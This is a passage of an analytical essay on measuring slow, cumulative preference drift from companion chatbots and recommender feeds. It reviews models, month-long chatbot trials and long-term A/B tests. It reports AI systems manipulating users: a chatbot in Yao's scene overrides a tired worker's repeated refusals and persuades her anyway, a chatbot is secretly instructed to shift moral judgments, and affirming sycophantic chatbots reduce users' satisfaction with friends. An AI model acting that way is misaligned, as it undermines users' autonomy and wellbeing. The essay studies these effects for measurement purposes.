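In their simulations, each click raised or lowered interest in an item by at most 0.01, and starting interests lay between −1 and 1. Four of the five recommenders they tested soon narrowed both what they showed and what the user most liked to the five items with the strongest positive reinforcement. The fifth, which chose items at random, also pushed interests towards extremes, but slowly. They suggest steadily adding new items so that the recommender shows each one only a limited number of times. This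 is possible with a catalogue but not with a companion chatbot, because the user talks to the same one every evening.

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) reject models that predict unlimited interest, because nobody's interest in anything is infinite. Jiang and colleagues note that their results also extend to interests confined to a bounded range, where a person instead ends up at the edge of the scale. Li and colleagues add that such spirals don't always escalate, because other experiences and people can weaken them. Compounding is therefore most plausible over a stretch of months, after which something slows it down.

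### What could produce these curves

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes modeling preference change with either a formula borrowed from earlier research or one learned from data. Most of the formulas below are borrowed, and they show what a psychological process would do if it worked as assumed. Trials are needed to measure how strongly any of these processes operates in people who use chatbots.

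Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people rated the proportions of made-up products an average of 0.2 points more attractive on a seven-point scale each time they saw them. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03. Curmei and colleagues model the process by moving a person's preferences a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards whatever the recommender shows, so preferences change quickly at first and then level off.

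With the fraction set to 1%, the mere-exposure model gives the same path as the first worked example, including the 0.634 after 100 sessions. But nothing fades on an evening off in this model, so a session's stepwise effect is 1% of the distance still to go. This effect falls from 0.01 in the first session to 0.0037 in the hundredth, and the charges add up to 0.634 instead of 1.0. Two men with identical histories could produce different penalties, because the penalty depends on what would have happened if they had taken evenings off.

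The fading in the first example is closer to hedonic adaptation, in which people drift back towards a baseline after a change. Curmei and colleagues cite one study in which students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days, and another in which enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between 10 and 60 seconds into listening. These periods are far shorter than half a year with a chatbot. In the model, preferences close a fixed fraction of the distance to the baseline at each step. If mere exposure moves the man towards the chatbot at 1% a day and adaptation moves him back at 1%, he settles halfway, at 0.5. The penalty remains 0.005 a session after he has stopped moving, because each conversation prevents a small recovery.

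*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) finds a similar balance for opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. A user feels a pull towards his original opinion, with weight α, and a pull towards what the recommender shows him, with weight γ. The recommender may settle into showing mostly one side or mostly the other. The long-run gap between the average opinions that result is

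2 · γ / (α + γ) · (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the share of recommendations from the less-shown side. If the two pulls are equal and ε is 5%, the gap is 0.9, nearly half the scale. The formula depends on the ratio of the pulls and not on their size. Making both a hundred times weaker would make each recommendation's effect tiny and leave the final gap at 0.9, though the user would take much longer to get there.

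Satiation, a form of habituation, usually works against drift. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model a person who tires of a song through repetition and recovers when it stops. Each play adds 1 to a satiation level, and a share γ of the level carries over to the next step. Enjoyment is a base value minus a multiple of that level. With one of the settings they plot (γ = 50%) and no random variation, enjoyment of the same song falls from 3 to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 over four plays in a row. The first play causes half of the total drop in enjoyment that repetition can cause, so a per-session comparison would detect it. Liu and colleagues also show that when all the songs are equally good and equally tiring, the best strategy is to rotate them, which pushes a recommender towards variety. If γ were 99%, though, satiation would build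 up as slowly as the drift in the first example.

Reinforcement changes preferences less steadily. Curmei and colleagues model a person who moves towards content that turns out better than expected and away from content that disappoints. If a recommender always shows the current favourite, the person's interest in it rises at first. Once expectations catch up, a small disappointment sets off a decline, and the person gets bored before the cycle starts again with something else. A plain stepwise sum would count both the rise and the fall, and so overstate how far the person had moved by the end. Curmei and colleagues know of no evidence for such cycles in psychology and think they may point to a weakness in the model.

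*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already like and away from content they already dislike, in proportion to how strongly they feel. Each exposure to liked content makes the next more effective, so the drift compounds at first. It levels off as preferences align with the content, because the model represents only their direction. Suppose a person's liking for a topic starts at 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the model's step size is 0.02. Under the update rule, liking reaches 0.26 after 50 exposures, 0.59 after 100 and 0.98 after 200, with each exposure adding less than 0.008.

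In a variant in the same paper, people become less sensitive as exposures accumulate. With the fastest-starting settings that Dean and Morgenstern work through, the same person goes from 0.1 to nearly 0.2 at the first exposure and to 0.74 by the tenth. A per-session limit of 0.02 would catch this at the first exposure. Real people may sometimes change most at the start too. According to the psychological research that *Constructive Alignment* reviews, making a choice is most likely to change people's preferences when those preferences are already weak or uncertain. Someone in his first weeks in a new city could have such preferences.

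Influence can also compound as trust grows. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates people who repeat an AI system's claims more often as they come to trust it. The system may then mistake the repeats for new evidence. In each round, the new trust level is 60% of the old one plus 40% of the system's confidence. If confidence stays at 0.9, trust that starts at 0.2 rises to 0.48, 0.65 and 0.75 over three rounds, and the number of repeats per round goes from two to three, the most the simulation allows. Influence levels off as trust approaches the system's confidence. The drift here is in the AI system's beliefs, and the researchers wrote the trust rule themselves. Training the systems to discount inherited reports cut the drift and two related errors by 65% to 91% on average.

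A chatbot with a memory may also compound the drift. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) argues from illustrative scenes, without data, that the replies a user accepts stay in the history and shape the next ones, so the chatbot responds more to its picture of the user and less to what the user has just typed. In one scene, a tired worker says several times that she doesn't want to write a report that night. The chatbot treats each refusal as a sign that she needs an easier way to do it, and eventually persuades her to write it. She finishes in half an hour, feels rather proud, and trusts the chatbot more the next time.

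Yao points out that the user's experience may improve as she drifts, which makes the drift hard for her to notice. Careful reasoning may not protect her. Yao discusses a formal model in which an ideally rational user, with no emotions or social needs, updates correctly on each new piece of information and can still come to believe something false. The man in the new city might therefore sincerely report higher satisfaction in a survey every month.

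## Do people change over weeks of chatbot use?

People do change on some measures, though mostly by small amounts. Trials published in 2025 and 2026 followed people through repeated chatbot use for five days to four weeks. In several trials, people became more willing to confide in an AI, while their loneliness and mental health hardly changed. In the largest trial, people also grew more attached to friendly chatbots while enjoying them less.

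The shape of each change matters as well as its size, because a per-session penalty can miss a shift that builds slowly.

### A month of daily conversations

The clearest evidence that people change whom they want to talk to comes from a four-week trial that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported other results from the same 981 people, so the two papers count as one trial.

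Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics (such as how history shaped modern technology), or anything they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could select more than one answer.

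| Assigned topic | Would choose a chatbot, day 1 → day 28 | Would choose a person, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The trial had no group without a chatbot, but the impersonal group did the same daily task, so it serves as a partial comparison. The personal group's willingness to choose a chatbot rose by 12.8 percentage points relative to that group. The personal group also started 11 points higher, a bigger gap than random assignment usually produces. After adjusting for people's first answers, Shi and colleagues still found the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were three times as high in the personal group.

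Spread evenly over 28 days, 12.8 points is less than half a point a day. If each group had about 330 people, the share ticking a box on any one day would have a sampling error of about 2.5 points. A daily comparison of the groups would almost certainly not have detected a change that small.

The researchers asked only twice, so we don't know whether the change spread evenly. The average may also hide sudden changes. A rise of 11.6 points could mean that about one person in nine changed their answer, perhaps in a single evening, while everyone else kept theirs.

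In shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, 944 people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. The researchers asked them before and after which partner they would choose. The counts from beforehand imply that 67.7% of the AI group and 62.2% of the stranger group initially preferred an AI. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group and 45.5% of the stranger group said they would choose an AI next time. The preference for AI therefore rose by about 2 points after talking to an AI and fell by nearly 17 after talking to a stranger, though a slight change in the wording of the human option may account for some of this. The AI conversation has a large effect, about 25 points, when compared with talking to a stranger, but a very small one when compared with what people said beforehand.

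Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the month, but the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain this. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after adjusting for their first answers. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month might have led some of them to talk for longer.

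The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use, when the average was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. That starting point already included any effects of the first week, just as a stepwise baseline includes any effects of earlier sessions.

The two papers also support different conclusions about personal conversations. For the same amount of use, people assigned to personal topics were slightly less dependent at the end than people who chose their own topics, but their preferences had moved at least as far towards AI. Penalising emotional dependence would therefore favour personal conversations, while penalising changes in whom people confide in would count against them.

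### One session compared with twenty

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials that come close to the comparison we need. In one, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to one once and answered the final questions a month later.

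The researchers varied the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations in different amounts. The friendliest version joked, expressed emotions and described experiences it had supposedly had, while the least friendly was cold and formal. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a version.

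After a month of sessions, people with the friendlier versions were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people with the colder ones. Among people who had only one session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Beliefs about whether AI systems are really conscious followed the same pattern, with a difference of 4.9 points after a month of use and 0.9 after one session.

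If twenty sessions contributed equally to the 5.8 points, each added 0.29 points. The margin of error on the monthly figure was about 2.6 points either way, nine times as large, so even a trial with two thousand people would have missed an effect that small from a single session. But the single-session trial doesn't show how people felt right after the chat, so a larger effect may have appeared that day and faded within the month.

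### Liking it less and missing it more

People in the month-long trial also rated every conversation. In the first session, they found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the friendlier versions and rose by 0.19 for the colder ones. People were getting used to the friendliness. They never rated the friendlier versions as more helpful.

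Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Their ratings rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so the end of the trial may have caused some of it.

As another behavioral measure, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to trials. Averaged over all the versions, friendliness made no clear difference to how many people said goodbye.

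Users of the friendly chatbot found it less engaging as the month went on, but they finished the month wanting more AI companionship than users of the cold versions. A developer who judged each session by its engagement ratings would conclude that the chatbot's influence on its users was weakening. If the distance measure relied on such ratings, the penalty for friendliness would shrink over the month.

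Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their enjoyment of the conversations and their sadness at parting rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% enjoyed the conversations more without becoming sadder at parting, and 23% became sadder at parting while enjoying the conversations less. About one more person ended up in this last group for every 23 who used a friendly version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the friendly version was combined with emotional topics.

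The best evidence of a gap that widened from week to week comes from comparing conversation topics. Participants were randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics. After the first week, those discussing their emotions scored 7.2 points higher on reliance, which included wanting to take problems to the chatbot and acting on its advice. After the fourth week, the gap was 10.1 points. The gap in willingness to share personal information grew from 4.2 points to 9.3. Still, nearly three-quarters of the final gap in reliance was present after one week.

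### Changes that arrive early and last

Agreeable chatbots produced an even flatter curve. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, often involving a doubtful decision such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. One group used a chatbot that affirmed whatever they thought, another used one that stayed neutral, and a third used one that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot.

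Every week, the chatbot users rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to the AI and to people close to them. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a small effect. The difference between the two groups appeared early and then persisted, although the paper describes people becoming, over three weeks, nearly as likely to consult the AI as their friends.

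This looks more like a quick shift than a slow drift, although the first weekly survey came after several conversations and could have missed some gradual change early on. The survey before the trial covered AI chatbots in general, so it isn't a reliable baseline for the particular chatbot each person used. The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so their answers can't show week-by-week change.

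A separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that one session is enough to produce effects of a similar size. After a single chatbot conversation about a problem, 592 people predicted how discussing it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26). A per-session comparison with a neutral reply could detect effects like these if averaged over hundreds of users.

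In the three-week trial, people with the affirming chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), but they spent no less time with other people. If the man in the new city reacted like this, he would see his brother as often as before but enjoy it slightly less, and a penalty based on the number of visits would not reflect that change.

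From session to session, people did feel increasingly understood by both the affirming and the neutral chatbot, and the increase was steeper with the affirming one. Neither chatbot kept any memory between sessions, so accumulated knowledge of the user can't explain the increase. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, feelings of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

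In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how long a shift in moral judgments lasts after a single sitting of chatbot conversations. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, and four with one that avoided moral questions. Of the participants, 47 rated the cases again 14 to 16 days later.

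When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed. The paper describes the effect as strengthening over the two weeks, but the further change after the conversation was too small to distinguish from chance, so the data support only the weaker conclusion that the shift didn't fade much.

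Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle of the scale when people rate the same thing twice, and the chatbot always argued in that direction, so the shift might have happened without it. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this explanation. The result in the stricter direction comes from only 26 people, because the others had no initial ratings low enough for the chatbot to raise.

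If the result holds up, a stepwise penalty should catch the shift from the first conversation, which moved some ratings by more than a point. But the shift may still fade slowly. If it faded by 1% a day, as in the earlier worked example, 86% of it would remain after 15 days, and a trial of 47 people was too small to distinguish that from no fading. Participants also found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so asking users whether they felt influenced would not have revealed the shift.

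### When every group changes together

Most of these results come from comparing one chatbot with another, which can't detect a change that all the chatbots produce. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found several such changes. In the study, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, one had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, and one had no personal information.

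People felt 0.15 points closer to the chatbot with each session, on a scale where the average was about 4.2. They also found it more competent and more useful each day, reported deeper conversations, and became more willing to follow its advice. Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups.

If a penalty had used the version without personal information as its no-op, since it is the blandest of the three, the penalty would have been close to zero on every day of the trial, because closeness barely differed between that version and the others. Yet closeness rose by about 0.6 points across participants between the first session and the fifth. These results from real people show how a penalty measured against a neutral reply can miss growth that occurs with every version. However, the trial had no group that used no chatbot, so some of the growth might have come from getting used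 to the study or from thinking about relationships for five days in a row.

The daily rise in closeness was 0.19 times the ordinary variation in a person's answers between sessions. That is close to the 0.2 ratio in the earlier example of measurement error, but Akbulut and colleagues could see the trend because they averaged over nearly a thousand people. They fitted a straight line to five days of data, so we can't tell whether the growth was already slowing.

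Memory affected one measure, the number of personal details people revealed. That number grew in every group, but about 60% faster with the chatbot that remembered them. People did not report sharing more with that version than with the others. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

Five days of chatbot advice also made people less comfortable asking friends and experts for it if they had used the version with memory or the version with no personal information. This did not happen to those whose chatbot had been given their questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest a chatbot that draws on stored facts seems more like a machine, and is therefore harder to treat as a substitute for a person. If this guess is right, a small design choice could prevent part of the shift.

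### Trials in which little changed

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships.

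The chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but the difference was gone by day 21. Surveys given only at the beginning and end of the trial would have missed this rise and fall.

Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued their assigned activity. Of the 65 people who replied in each group, 14 in the chatbot group had chatted with Replika after the payments stopped, and 40 in the other group had played the word games. Unlike most of the other trials, this follow-up measured what people did, and its results count against the idea that three weeks with a companion chatbot usually creates a habit. They are weaker evidence about people who seek out such a chatbot for themselves.

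Small trials can also miss real effects. The smallest difference that a trial of 155 people in two groups can reliably detect is nearly half a standard deviation, more than twice the size of the main effects Ibrahim and colleagues found.

Two earlier trials that Guingrich and Graziano describe also had mixed results. In 2021, Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. People liked it less and confided in it less over time, and at the end they did not consider it a friend. In 2025, Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use popular chatbots for social and emotional conversations over five weeks, while another 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to the chatbots but no more dependent on them, and they increasingly liked spending time with other people.

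The larger trials also had null results. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a friendlier chatbot made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing, though people who discussed their emotions ended up very slightly worse off than those who discussed politics. Ibrahim and colleagues found that affirmation had no significant effect on how much people felt understood by other humans or on their willingness to admit they might be wrong.

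In these trials, preferences about AI seem to change more readily than wellbeing does. A developer who tracked only loneliness or depression would probably have concluded from most of them that users weren't changing.

### Who stayed, and what they were using

None of the trials lasted long enough to follow a change as slow as that of the man in the new city, which took half a year. The trials also lost participants, and some lost many more than others.

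| Trial | People at the start | People who finished | Last questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | 1,911 | 981 analysed | Day 28 |
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated sessions | 2,028 | 89% | End of the month |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, chatbot groups | About three-quarters of 1,400 | 84% | End of week 3 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 1,107 | 992 analysed | Day 5 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 155 | Four weeks after the last session |
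| Teng and colleagues | 53 | 47 | 14 to 16 days after the conversations |

The loss of participants matters most in the first row. Shi and colleagues excluded people who missed too many daily tasks or used the chatbot too little, as planned in advance. The result therefore leaves out anyone who got bored with ChatGPT in the second week and stopped, and these people may well have been the least likely to shift towards it.

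Nearly everyone in these trials was a paid volunteer with a daily quota. The quota helps researchers because it stops the keenest users from choosing to use the chatbot most. But it also means the trials can't show how effects might compound when people who grow attached to a chatbot use it more, as they can in ordinary life. Daily use in the trial with OpenAI, for example, stayed at about five minutes throughout.

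Most outcomes are also self-reported in questionnaires. Shi and colleagues note that they don't know whether people who said they would confide in an AI later did. The questionnaires themselves may be poor measures. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing dependence scales were a poor fit for young adults who described themselves as dependent on AI.

The chatbot can also change during a trial. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 110 people's weekly conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which kept a memory between sessions, over four weeks. When users described inner distress, the chatbot's estimated chance of replying with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points from the first week to the fourth. Replies that set a limit or referred the user elsewhere became more common. Users expressed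 much the same kinds of distress throughout, so a change in what they brought up does not seem to explain the trend.

Changes in a chatbot's replies during a trial make it harder to interpret changes in its users. If people feel less understood in the fourth week, they may have got used to the chatbot, or it may have stopped asking them questions. A per-session penalty would face the same problem if it used the chatbot's usual reply as its no-op (the baseline for comparison), because that reply would have changed between week one and week four.

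Records of ordinary use avoid the quotas and payments but have other limitations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who submits ratings could be the reason. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, which is a concern for any system that learns from such ratings.

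To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, without linking conversations from the same person. Their method can find a single alarming transcript among a million, but it would miss the man in the new city because his transcripts are all unremarkable.

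## How can an experiment separate one day's effect from months of exposure?

Internet companies faced this problem with advertisements years before anyone ran month-long trials of chatbots. Adding ads to a page usually brings more clicks on the first day, but over the following weeks people may learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this ads blindness, and they call the opposite change, when people become more willing to click, ads sightedness. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to measure such changes separately from the ads' immediate effect.

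An ordinary test mixes one day's effect with the effect of months of exposure. Suppose Google shows one random group the existing page and another a page with more ads for three months. On day 90, the difference in clicks between the groups includes both the effect of that day's extra ads and the effect of the previous 89 days. Subtracting the difference found on day 1 doesn't isolate the effect of those earlier days, because the immediate effect of extra ads may have changed with the season or with unrelated updates to the site. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that learned changes in users' behavior are often so much smaller than the immediate effect that even slight shifts in the immediate effect can hide them.

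Their solution was to add another group that sees version B:

1. Pick a random group of users and show them version B every day. This is the lasting group.
2. Each day, draw a fresh random group from a large pool of people who normally see version A. Show them version B for that day only, then return them to the pool.
3. Compare the two groups' clicks on the same day.
4. Repeat this daily, and plot how the difference grows.

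Both groups see the same version on the same day, so a holiday or a site update affects them alike. They differ only in what they saw before, so a difference in clicks shows what the lasting group has learned. (Google's groups actually consist of cookies, small files that identify a browser, which only roughly correspond to people.)

Google can also show everyone version A after the three months and check whether the people who had version B still behave differently. This "post-period" measures the same learning, but only at the end.

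### Four groups and two kinds of comparison

The same design would work for the man in the new city and his chatbot. In the earlier example, where each conversation moved him 0.01 and 1% of the shift faded daily, the average shift after 100 evenings in each of four groups of people like him would be:

| | Chatbot tonight | No chatbot tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on the 99 earlier evenings | Lasting group: 0.634 | Paused group: 0.624 |
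| No chatbot on the earlier evenings | Fresh group: 0.010 | Control group: 0 |

Comparing the fresh group with the control group gives the stepwise result, 0.010, because the two groups have the same history and differ only in what happens tonight. Comparing the lasting group with the control group gives the cumulative result, 0.634. Google's method would report the difference between the lasting and fresh groups, 0.624, as learning.

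But the fresh group consists of newcomers, and the man is no longer one, so his own stepwise comparison is between the lasting group and the paused group. The first day of Google's post-period provides a paused group. In this example, the choice of comparison makes no difference, because one evening adds 0.010 in either row. In the compounding example, the 50th session adds 0.026 for someone who has had the other 49 but only 0.010 for a newcomer. An experiment with all four groups could therefore test for compounding, but none of the chatbot trials described earlier had all four.

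A chatbot's memory would complicate the comparison. Google can show both groups the same ads, but a chatbot that remembers its users would have months of notes on the lasting group and none on the fresh group. The difference between the groups would then reflect both those notes and changes in the people.

Switching people to a different version for a day may itself affect them. YouTube runs both kinds of test, and *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) warns that moving people in and out of an experiment can disorient them. Few people would notice one day of extra ads, but they probably would notice if their chatbot became affectionate for a day and then businesslike again, and they might be hurt.

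### What Google found

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of search ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve and then settled. It rose when people had been seeing better ads and fell when they had been seeing worse ones. The curve has the same shape as the example in which shifts add up and fade, and it shows no sign of the runaway growth that compounding can produce. However, the study measured clicks on search ads, where trust and loneliness matter little.

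In response to the results, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear in 2011, so that the ranking took account of an ad's long-term effect on users. It also found strong long-term effects on its mobile search pages and cut the number of ads there by about 50% over two years, although a short test might have favoured more ads. Google reported that this reduction benefited both users and the business.

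Ads blindness costs Google money, so the company had a financial reason to look for and correct it. The same design would work equally well for measuring users' growing attachment to a chatbot, but the chatbot company might find that the long-term effect raised its revenue. It would then have no financial reason to reduce that attachment.

LinkedIn applied the method to ads in its feed. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) kept about a million members at each ad density. They compared each group with members of a pool of about 50 million, who saw that density only 0.42% of the time. The learned change in clicks was much smaller than the immediate one, but most of the learned effects had not levelled off after three months. Daily users adapted quickly, while people who had not visited for a month took longer, perhaps partly because they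 had fewer sessions to learn from.

Microsoft uses a simpler method for many of its tests, one that needs no fresh group. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, take the difference between the lasting and control groups in a later period and subtract the difference in the first period. This counts any change in the immediate effect as learning, but they argue that such changes are rarely large enough to matter in ordinary software tests. I am less confident that this holds for chatbots, because Chu and colleagues found that a chatbot's replies to distressed users changed over four weeks.

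### When a longer test gives a different answer

In one of the longest tests of this kind, the music service Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different numbers of ads and kept the assignments fixed for 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The groups received from 2.7 to 5.0 ads an hour. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% at the end. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a test lasting a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

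By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced total listening by 2.1%. About 18% of that decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42% came from people using it on fewer days, and 40% from people who didn't use it at all that month. A comparison that began each time someone opened the app would have missed those last two causes, which made up about four-fifths of the effect.

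A second Pandora experiment, by Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025), changed the ad load for more than seven million people over 18 months. As in the first experiment, the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, but the effect on subscription purchases settled in less than six months. The right length for a test therefore depends on which outcome is being measured, even among users of the same app.

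Effects can also shrink. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with reminder videos, in which the effect on app use fell from 12.8% in the first period to 5.3% in the second and then stayed at about that level. The effect on night-time use kept falling, from 13.8% to 3.6% by the ninth period. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a new button on Microsoft's news page that drew 28% more clicks than the one it replaced. The extra clicks faded within days, and the researchers think most came from confused people looking for the old button.

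A harmful change can look harmless if an experiment measures only the people who stay. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, simulated a streaming service that puts ads between videos. Clicks per active user rose in the first week and later returned almost to normal, so the change looked good in the short run and neutral in the long run. But more users had left, and the total clicks the service could expect from its users fell. With a companion chatbot, the bias could run the other way if the people who dislike the chatbot are the most likely to leave, as may have happened in the month-long ChatGPT trial.

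Facebook has kept a randomly chosen 0.5% of users almost free of ads since 2013. It assigns them when they open an account, so earlier exposure to ads on the site can't affect the comparison. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 users in 2022, nine years after the group began. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people who didn't. To measure how much users valued Facebook, the researchers offered them money to give it up for a month, with a small chance that the offer would be carried out. The median amount people wanted was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

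Time spent on Facebook alone would suggest that ads make it noticeably worse for users, but asking users what the service was worth to them showed no clear effect. The researchers suggest that ads may simply take people to other sites. Most of the researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, at some point during the research. Their survey reached only current users, so it left out anyone who had quit Facebook because of the ads. They found no difference between the two groups among either newer or longer-standing users, but a single survey can't show whether the same people changed over those nine years.

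### Switching a feed on and off

An experiment on a feed that recommends political posts comes closer to testing whether such systems change what people want. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The main analysis covers 4,965 people.

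Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it moved their views by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero. The group already using the algorithm was three times as large, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a reversal of the same size.

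There was therefore no sign that switching the algorithm off undid the effects of switching it on. The evidence is indirect, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

The accounts that people followed suggest a reason for the asymmetry. People newly exposed to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. The researchers found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The chronological feed is a natural no-op for X, but the algorithm had already changed what was in it. A penalty based on comparing existing users with and without the algorithm would have been close to zero, even though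 the algorithm may already have influenced them.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had tested only what happened when features were removed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies that restored a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarization or other political attitudes. The X result is a reason not to take this as proof that the algorithms never had an effect. But it can't explain all the null results, because on X neither switch affected people's party loyalty or their hostility towards the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

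Stray and colleagues ran their own experiment for six months, using a browser extension to change the posts that 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, for example by promoting posts that might appeal to both sides. Hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. They found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or empathy for political opponents. They think six months was probably long enough for the effects to settle, because industry experience suggests that users adjust in about three. Pandora's listeners took four or five times as long, though political feelings may not change at the same speed as listening habits.

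Random assignment of individuals can also miss effects that depend on everyone changing together, because when a few thousand people switch feeds, the rest of the network keeps posting as before. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled what would happen if all users had a chronological feed, and found that the two sides of the debate became less separated. This result comes from a model, but it is compatible with the X experiment, which found no effect on individual polarization.

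### How many people a test needs

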